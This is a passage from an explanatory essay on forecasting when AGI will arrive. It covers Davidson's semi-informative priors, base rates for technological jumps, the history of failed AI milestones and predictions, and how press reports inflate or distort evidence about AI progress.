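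Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *f*, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all the arguments behind it fairly weak and thinks that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. (An illustrated guide to the report, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives his best guess for *f* as 4%. That is a slip: 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that he derives from an *f* of 1/300.)

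### Research and computation instead of years

Calendar years are a crude way to count trials in a fast-growing field. Davidson's first alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a few decades, and even after a thousand years of failure, the chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever.

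To find *f* for these trials, he estimates a typical field's growth from American research effort as a whole, which grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. AI research therefore completes trials more than twice as fast as a typical field, which raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, made at the end of 2020, from 4% to 8%.

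The other alternative counts 1% increases in the computation used for the largest AI system so far. That computation grows faster still, because chips get cheaper while companies spend more on them. To compare research with computation, Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. Since 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, which gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

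He also tries anchors from biology. In one, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers train a system with as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which he puts at about 10^24 operations. In another, he uses the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. The biological versions give probabilities between 12% and 22%, and his average for computation is 15%.

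These figures depend on guesses about spending. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, and Davidson considered a cautious case of $100 million by 2036 and an aggressive one of $100 billion. Repeating the calculation today would mean counting the growth since 2020 as failed trials. Growth faster than he assumed uses up more trials without producing AGI, which lowers the chance of success for each remaining trial, but if that growth continues, more trials will fit in before 2036.

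Davidson's final estimates combine the different trial definitions and include some probability that AGI is impossible. As trials fail, the estimates give more weight to the versions under which those failures were more likely.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for yearly trials | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
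| AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic starting point (a higher *f*) can lower her forecast. Suppose she gives impossibility a 20% chance at the start and otherwise uses yearly trials. With an *f* of 1/100, her forecast in 2020 is a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. With an *f* of 1/10, it is 5.9%, because 64 failures are so unlikely under the higher *f* that they raise her probability that AGI is impossible to 67%.

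Davidson's central estimate of 8% for 2036 assumes only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, but it is often quoted without that date. He calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, so 4.6% is the better figure to compare with forecasts made now.

### From the prior to a forecast

A prior of 5.6% equals odds of 10 to 169, so reaching even odds takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 17. Four independent milestones with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16, which gives 49%. (If the last three largely followed from the first, as in the warehouse example, the four would give only 14%.) Starting from *f* = 1/300, the forecaster would need a combined ratio of 37, or slightly more than five such milestones. Under Laplace's rule she would need only 7, or slightly less than three. Two people can therefore agree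 on how strong each piece of evidence is and still need amounts that differ by more than two milestones, because they made different assumptions about 1956.

A starting point of 20%, as in the shop example, already implies a combined ratio of about 4 compared with this prior. That may be reasonable, since the person in isolation knows nothing of what AI systems have learned to do since 1956. But she can't use the evidence that takes her from 5.6% to 20% again to go from 20% to 50%. She also can't use growth in research and computation as new evidence if her prior already counts them as trials.

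Some evidence is easier to include by changing the number of failed years. A forecaster who is sure that today's systems are at least four years from AGI can count 2027 to 2030 as years that have already failed. With *f* = 1/100, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 3.4%. Davidson recommends such a correction because his model gives too much probability to the next few years if existing systems are clearly far from AGI. He would raise the estimate to reflect surveys of AI researchers, whose forecasts were higher than his, and thinks that economic history could raise or lower it.

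### Objections to the model

Some readers think the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so that year's research was not an attempt that happened to fail. Researchers were working on early parts of the problem, which later parts depended on. On this view, a probability for the first trial is meaningless and can't be used to estimate the probability for trials 70 years later.

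Davidson agrees that it is unrealistic to assume repeated independent attempts, but replies that one can instead read the model as a probability distribution over how long AGI takes. With *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, it gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of effort and a 50% chance within the first three. He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which make early success very unlikely, as they should. But when he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred.

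This answers the complaint about 1957, but only if we don't know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson calculates that, under Laplace's rule, his 20% chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4% if two independent problems have remained unsolved despite attempts since 1956, and to 0.8% if three have. The 0.8% would stay the same even if researchers had already solved 997 other problems, because success on independent problems is no evidence about the remaining three. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since a technique that solves one problem in AI often helps with another. Still, a forecaster who believes that memory and learning from experience are separate unsolved problems has a reason to give a lower probability than the simple model does.

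The objection that the result depends on the choice of reference class is harder to answer. Within the class that Davidson finds most informative, his values for *f* range from 1/3000 to 1/50, which changes the probability of AGI in the next decade by a factor of 24. Reviewers of his report proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Epoch AI, which is sympathetic to the approach, describes the choice of classes and the increases from the other trial definitions as the most important part of the approach.

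Davidson doesn't claim to have found the right reference class. He hopes that several weak arguments together will exclude extreme values, and he published a tool for readers to enter their own values. He answers the comparison with alchemy by pointing out that no serious scientific field now has alchemy as a central aim, that people have failed at it for far longer, and that the resources going into it aren't growing. Human beings also show that general intelligence is physically possible, while nothing comparable exists for the philosopher's stone. These differences justify a lower *f*, an earlier start date and more weight on impossibility for alchemy, but they don't determine whether *f* for AGI should be 1/100 or 1/1000.

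The same vagueness makes the model insensitive to definitions. Davidson concedes that his judgments about "ambitious" technologies would probably not change if AGI became slightly easier or harder to achieve. Surveyed researchers gave dates 69 years apart for automating all tasks and for automating all occupations, so a prior that treats similar definitions alike leaves out a distinction that matters to forecasters.

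Critics also object that the model leaves out visible progress. It would give the same 5.6% even if the best AI system in December 2026 could only play draughts. Davidson left such evidence out deliberately, so that people could form a starting estimate before considering it, and he accepts that for some readers it is the most important evidence. He also says the model isn't useful when we can measure how far something has come and how fast it is progressing, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the disagreement about near-term AGI is over whether test scores or time horizons measure the distance to AGI equally well. If they did, extrapolating them would be better than using any base rate.

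The academic reviewers worried about how precise the numbers look, and Davidson regards anything beyond one significant figure as meaningless. One reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability at all, since it would be 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which we know nothing. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. Some people later took the reviews as a reason not to base decisions on the report. A defender answered that the reviewers had mostly criticised its precision and its use of a single probability, which doesn't show that the estimate is too high or too low. This reply is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer 8% to 3% or 15%.

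A historical test would help more than further argument. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well his method would have predicted them. He had not done this when he published, so his report gives no evidence that the method's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Abrupt jumps in technology

Another base rate comes from technologies that suddenly leapt ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts (2015) collected such cases to judge whether AI might make a similar leap on the way to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), last updated in 2020, lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The large jumps include the Pyramid of Djoser, in structure height, and the steamship Great Eastern, in ship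 size.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports ten large jumps in 37 trends. That ratio would exaggerate how common large jumps are, because the project was looking for them and offered bounties to people who sent them in.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by looking at 50 technologies that he considered roughly a random selection. He found big jumps in 4 to 12 of them, or 8% to 24%. For a technology that has a big jump at some point, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1%. If AI is typical of his sample, the chance of a big jump in the next ten years is about 1% to 2%, since AI might never have one.

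Both projects rely on judgment about what counts as a jump. Sempere classified the technologies himself, and his *Added techprior database* (2020) lists aviation as a big discontinuity on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. The measured size of a jump also depends on the trend one expected. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was itself speeding up along a hyperbolic curve.

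The frequency of sudden jumps in technology is most useful for deciding how far to trust a steady trend. If AGI could come from a jump, it might arrive with few milestones beforehand, and a year without any would be weaker evidence against it. But even a reliable frequency wouldn't give a date for AGI, because a system could leap ahead on one measure and remain far below people on others. The Great Eastern, for example, was a huge advance in size but not in everything else that matters about a ship. A forecaster also can't simply add the chance of a jump to Davidson's estimate, because some of the technologies in his reference classes may themselves have arrived through jumps.

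## What followed earlier milestones that were taken as signs of AGI?

Davidson's model treats each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop as an identical failure to develop AGI. But in several of those years, a machine did something that well-informed people took as a sign that AGI was close.

### The perceptron and four forecasts from 1958

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. The first one was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors whose signals passed through adjustable connections, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. When the machine gave a wrong answer, it changed the strength of those connections. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain'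 Teaches Itself".

The simple perceptron could not learn some very easy distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits of this kind. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a standard textbook as saying that funding for such networks then dwindled to almost nothing. Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that the approach was abandoned largely because its rival, symbolic AI, which programs machines with explicit rules, was gaining authority. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and today's language models are enormous descendants of them. Rosenblatt had backed the right kind of machine, but anyone who took his demonstration as a sign that human-like intelligence was imminent was wrong by decades.

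Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made their forecasts in a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and that appeared in print the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Together with a colleague, they had written a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs could tell two printed characters apart, play a fair game of checkers or compose music. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he predicted that within ten years:

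1. a computer would be world chess champion;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of this had happened by 1967. Chess took 40 years instead of ten, and most psychological theories are still not programs. The other two predictions are harder to score, because someone has to decide which theorems are important and which critics count. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found this to be a common problem with old long-range forecasts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the lecture at the time. Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email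 exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said that he would make them again. That is defensible as a judgment about which problems computers would eventually solve, but it doesn't help with predicting when.

### Minsky's forecast of 1970

In 1970, Life magazine published an article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford that combined a camera, wheels and a program for planning its movements. The journalist, Brad Darrach, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, and that it would reach genius level within months after that. No such machine existed by 1978, and people still cite the quotation as a classic example of AI hype.

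Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Muehlhauser traces the denial through several histories and finds good reasons to distrust the article. It misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when the real robot could barely negotiate a straight corridor. Minsky was optimistic, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But a generation is a much looser deadline than three to eight years. Anyone who uses the Life quotation to show that experts forecast badly is relying on a report that may be false.

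Muehlhauser thinks people also exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable, within 20 years, of doing any work a man can do. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. This defence is weaker because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even when machines are better at everything. Simon did not qualify his claim about what machines would be capable of.

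Other early forecasts also moved later. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

The famous optimists were atypical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% said computers would show adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% said it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent under 15 hours on the question in the 1960s, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them, but that with more than 40 hours he would have ended up closer to Shannon's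 view.

### Deep Blue and Watson

Some early AI researchers believed that chess would reveal the core of human intellect, and that a program able to beat the champion would therefore contain principles useful everywhere else. Many sceptics also linked chess mastery to general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would have to be generally intelligent.

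In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game chess match. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and evaluated them using rules its engineers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Deep Blue could only play chess, so both the optimists and Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires. Within ten years, chess programs of similar strength ran on ordinary personal computers, but this had not brought AGI any closer.

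IBM's next famous machine, Watson, beat the two most successful human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. For each clue, it searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored them by many different methods and pressed the buzzer if its confidence was high enough. The clues contain puns and indirect references, so the win looked more like understanding than a chess victory did. But Watson answered "Toronto" when asked to name an American city, which suggested that it understood less than the win implied.

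IBM said Watson would help doctors diagnose and treat disease. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project for cancer care and then shelved it, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health data business. A quiz clue has one short answer already written down, whereas a patient's records are incomplete and the right treatment may be in dispute. Watson's quiz performance was therefore not a sign of progress even in medicine, let alone that AGI was near.

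### AlphaGo and GPT-4

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and Deep Blue's method didn't work well on it. Shortly after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. The newspaper added that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

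In March 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's win at chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search combined the two. The networks learned from human games and then from playing against themselves. AlphaGo was better evidence of generality than Deep Blue had been, because a later version of the method also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human examples. But all of these games have exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise millions of times and always learn whether it had succeeded. Even within Go, strong play did not guarantee reliability. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a tactic that researchers had found using another program.

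OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same year. It could write code, explain jokes and, according to OpenAI, score in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, wrote that one could reasonably view it as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had thought acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, but that it succeeded beyond anything he could have imagined.

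It is too early to call GPT-4 a failed sign of AGI. It was released less than four years ago, so a 2023 forecast of AGI within ten years is still unresolved. Its successors have improved at many kinds of task at once, which did not happen after Deep Blue or Watson, but they remain poor at messy real-world work, as recorded in Wiblin's tally.

### Why the inferences failed

Most of these inferences assumed that success at one hard task is a step toward general ability. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames fallacies about intelligence for the field's repeated swings between optimism and disappointment. The first fallacy she listed at a workshop, summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum. The second is that what people find difficult is inherently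 difficult. Chess is hard for people and walking down a corridor is easy, but for computers it was the other way round.

Sceptics made the opposite mistake when they saw that existing programs couldn't do a task and concluded that no computer could, or none without general intelligence. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have it. Programs that nobody considers generally intelligent now translate well enough for everyday use.

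The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better in his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which attacked the methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected the report to be badly informed, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also used Dreyfus's criticism as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who credit Dreyfus on many points. Yet Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his arguments covered only computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. Shannon was more careful. In 1961 he suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of machine, in which no single component has a simple job, a description that fairly fits a neural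 network.

### Counting the predictions

Because famous cases may be unusual, several researchers have studied AI predictions as a group. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these predictions, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

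Predicted dates made at about the same time could differ by 50 years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to sound important but too late for anyone to check during the predictor's career. The paper found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected end of life.

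Its most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The analysis had used a column that recorded *how* each person arrived at a date, and one of its categories was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same name. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

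| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, though each is small. Many people who choose to work on AGI probably already thought it was achievable soon, so their earlier dates may reflect selection more than knowledge.

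AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection, leaving 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people answering surveys. People with exciting views may be more likely to announce them, which would explain the difference. All six predictions from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. However, predictions from before and after 2000 looked similar.

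Even the cleaned collection is a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed, found that they looked alike, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2015, three of the nine predictions have failed: the 10-year and 20-year predictions from 1990, and the 10-year prediction from 2000. The failed predictions average 13 years and the whole set averages 20, because short predictions fail first, even though people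 made the same predictions each time. If the failed predictions and the whole set look alike, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones.

A forecast that stays about 20 years away can be reasonable. If AGI had a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be 23 years, and it would still be 23 years after a decade of waiting. Sarma and colleagues observe that the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was also about two decades away, even though it was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median. It is unclear whether the surveyed researchers were responding to progress or repeating the old habit of predicting AGI in about 20 years.

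### "People have always said this"

The common reply to a new declaration of AGI, that people have been announcing it since the 1950s and have always been wrong, is only partly right as history. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. The original collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

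A bigger problem with this logic is that every declaration made before AGI first arrives must be false. Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2127, every declaration up to 2026 will have been false. That record is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

The failure of forecasts with deadlines shows that AGI had not arrived by 1978 or by 2000. But Davidson's prior already counts those years as failures, so Good's mistaken forecast for 1978 is no reason to lower it again.

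The record is more useful for judging the next declaration. If a prominent person is 99% likely to declare AGI near in a decade when it is near, and 10% likely to do so in other decades, a declaration would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to 71%. But in past booms, such declarations seem to have been common even though AGI was decades away. If the chance of a declaration in those other decades is 90% instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1 and the probability rises only to about 22%. This is a reason to ignore most declarations, but not to lower the probability below 20%.

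The ratio also depends on who declares AGI. The president of an AI company has reasons to do so whether or not AGI is near, while a long-standing sceptic would rarely do so without strong evidence. Discounting a declaration doesn't require discounting whatever prompted it, so a forecaster can disregard what Brockman said about Astra and still update on Astra's test results.

The sceptical argument is stronger when it is about the method of inference rather than the people making the inference. Success at chess, quiz questions and Go all looked like signs of general intelligence, but each time a narrow system succeeded and AGI was still at least ten years away. These cases make it more likely that the next impressive task can also be done without general intelligence, which lowers the milestone's likelihood ratio. How much lower depends on whether the new system can do only one thing, like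 Deep Blue, or many things that nobody built it for.

### When a machine's success stops counting

AI researchers complain that whenever a machine does something that used to require intelligence, critics decide that the task never required it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People now call this pattern the *AI effect*.

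It can be rational to think less of a task once a machine can do it. In 1960, people cared about chess as a test mainly because they thought a machine able to play it would also be able to do other things. Deep Blue showed that this was wrong by winning without being able to do any of those other things, so it was right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

The complaint is justified when critics change the standard but none of their other beliefs. Hofstadter's speculation implied that if Deep Blue won, either the program was generally intelligent or he was wrong about chess. A critic who concludes that he was wrong about chess should become less confident in his judgment of which tasks require general intelligence, including the next one he names. If he moves from chess to Go to conversation without becoming less certain, he is treating AGI as something no result could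 ever support, and by conservation of expected evidence he shouldn't count failures against it either.

Narrowness, the usual excuse for revising the standard, is also harder to claim for language models. Critics could dismiss Deep Blue because it only played chess, but the same language model now writes programs, translates and solves olympiad problems. Critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore stress reliability in unfamiliar situations instead of the range of tasks. This could be another revision of the standard or, as they say, what AGI meant all along. Simon's 1957 lecture partly supports them. He expected machines to handle the whole range of problems to which the human mind has been applied, including the "ill-structured" ones, with vague goals and no known method, that he thought made up most of an executive's important decisions.

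## What does a press report add to or hide from the evidence?

Most people outside a company learn about its milestones by reading about them, often in a story based on the company's own announcement. Invented details, like those in Life magazine's article about Shakey, are fairly easy to expose, but omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the story can be true.

### From the laboratory to the headline

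Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system has run a small shop at a profit for a year, the milestone in the earlier example. Suppose also that the company opened 40 shops, and 39 lost money. In the other one, employees stocked the shelves and twice restarted the system after it ordered far too much milk. The accounts left out the cost of running the model. In its technical report, the company claimed only that the shop had covered its rent and stock in eleven months out of twelve, but in its press release it called this "a profitable year". Months later, the company discovered that its own staff had made half of the purchases, and it added a note to its website. The journalist could have repeated the press release accurately and still badly misled readers about what AI can do.

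The 39 failures probably matter most to a forecaster, since a system that succeeds once in 40 tries can't replace a shopkeeper. They are also easy to leave out, because only the company knows about them.

Press reports on AI tend to leave out human help because the machine is the news. In December 2019, The New York Times ran a 1,500-word feature about Bakpax, an AI product for schools that shut down in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, found that the story relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and played down the work of teachers, who still had to write and digitise the assignments.

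Cost matters because some definitions of AGI, including Davidson's, require the machine to cost no more than a person. A shop that would make no profit if someone paid for the computing doesn't meet that standard.

A press report can change a study's claim even when the journalist has read the research. Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss a 2019 CNN story with the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. At the end of the story, CNN quoted an expert who stressed that this was the real message.

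Corrections help only the readers who see them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found existing answers on the internet. Weil's post has since been deleted, but people who read it on the first day and never returned to the subject would not learn from the deletion that the claim was wrong.

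### What an unreliable report does to a forecast

In the shop example, the forecaster's 20% estimate rises to 33% if the milestone happens and falls to 12.5% if it doesn't. Now she has only a press report that it happened.

Suppose the press reports a true milestone with a probability of 0.9. If there is no true milestone, it reports a false or inflated one with a probability of 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones. In 1,000 imagined cases, they give:

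| | AGI is near | AGI is not near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True milestone, with a report | 108 | 216 | 324 |
| No true milestone, but a report anyway | 24 | 168 | 192 |
| No report | 68 | 416 | 484 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A report appears in 516 cases. AGI is near in 132 of them (26%), and the milestone is real in 324 (about 63%). A report appears in 66% of the cases where AGI is near and 48% of the cases where it isn't, so the likelihood ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.4.

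The forecaster can get the same answer more quickly by averaging the 33% she would forecast if the milestone were real and the 12.5% she would forecast if it weren't, weighted by how likely each case is: 0.63 × 33.3% + 0.37 × 12.5% = 26%. This works because the model assumes that AGI being near affects the report only by making the milestone more likely. She can therefore skip the reporting probabilities and directly estimate how likely the story is to be true. If she is 90% sure of it, her forecast should be 31%. If she is 36% sure, the chance she gave the milestone before reading the report, her forecast should stay at 20%.

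Fewer false reports would help her more than better coverage of true milestones. If the press halved its rate of false reports from 0.3 to 0.15, a report would raise her estimate to 29%, compared with only 26% if the press instead reported every true milestone.

The shortcut also shows how to respond to a retraction. When she learns, after the date has passed, that the story was false and no other AI had reached the milestone, she should go to 12.5% rather than back to 20%, because she now knows that the milestone didn't happen.

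### The missing denominator

The chance of a false report depends heavily on how many attempts go unreported. Suppose 100 teams each try to get an AI system to run a shop, and none of the systems can do it. Each trial still has a 1% chance of looking like a success, perhaps because of a lucky season or an accounting mistake. The chance that all 100 trials look like failures is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one team sees a false success and has something to announce.

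The reader of the resulting story hears about one careful trial with a 1% error rate. She doesn't hear about the other 99. If the press reports every false success, and still reports a true milestone with a probability of 0.9, the number of attempts makes a large difference to what she should believe:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false success | Forecast after a report |
|---|---|---|
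| 1 | 1% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |

All three forecasts could follow from the same article, word for word.

These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same faulty accounting software, the chance of any false success would be lower, but several teams would tend to report one together. A second team's success would then do little to confirm the first. The denominator also matters when the success is genuine, because the headline "AI runs shop at a profit" could describe a system that made a profit in one shop out of 100 or one that did so in 95.

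### The best of many results

Reporting only the best result can also inflate a score, even if every test was run correctly. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 100 questions, and every version would get 50 right on average. Luck alone would make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 5, and the best of the 20 would typically be around 59. If the company published that score and then tested the same version on 100 new questions of the same difficulty, it would probably score about 50.

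When the versions really differ, the best scorer probably is better than most of the others, though by less than its score suggests. The effect grows as more people select. A company picks its best version, a press office picks the most striking test, and an editor picks the most striking announcement of the week. A repeat on fresh questions removes the inflation as long as the company has to publish the new score whatever it is. (Whether the questions measure anything worth knowing is a separate matter.)

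### Fifty outlets and one announcement

If fifty outlets run a story and all their journalists worked from the same press release, the stories are right or wrong together, so the forecaster should stay at 26%. If she instead multiplied her odds by 1.375, the exact ratio for one report, for each of the fifty stories, she would reach odds of about two million to one that AGI is near.

A second report is stronger evidence if its author examined the shop's accounts and would not have repeated the company's mistakes. If such a report is three times as likely to appear when the milestone is real as when it isn't, the chance that the milestone is real rises from 63% to 84%, and the forecast of near-term AGI rises to 30%. More independent reports can move the forecast towards 33% but not above it, because 33% would be her forecast if she had watched the shop herself all year. To go higher, she needs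 evidence of something other than this milestone.

The number of stories about an announcement mostly reflects how interesting editors found it. It is more useful to look for one story with something that wasn't in the press release, such as figures from the accounts or the judgment of an outsider who had seen them.

### Where exaggeration enters

Health news is a good place to study exaggeration because each story can be compared with a published paper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. The researchers looked for three ways of going beyond the paper: giving readers more direct advice, making a correlation sound more like a cause, and applying results from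 animals, cells or simulations to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Given how many stories followed each kind of release, these percentages imply that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories came from university releases that already exaggerated. Journalists added the exaggeration in the rest.

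The comparison doesn't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in news stories, because a scientist who approves an overstated release may also overstate the result in interviews. The measured rates of exaggeration are probably too low, because Sumner and colleagues used each paper as the baseline, and papers can exaggerate too.

Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more news coverage. For claims about causes, 57% of the exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Few releases contained caveats, but there was no sign that caveats put journalists off. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstatements of cause later became less common, so press offices may have taken notice.

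In AI news, the nearest equivalent to inferring effects in people from results in mice is treating success on a test as the ability to do a job. AI companies also often announce results without a peer-reviewed paper, so journalists have less to check the announcement against. Both are reasons to expect at least as much exaggeration as in health news, but no comparable study of AI announcements seems to exist.

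### Studies of AI news

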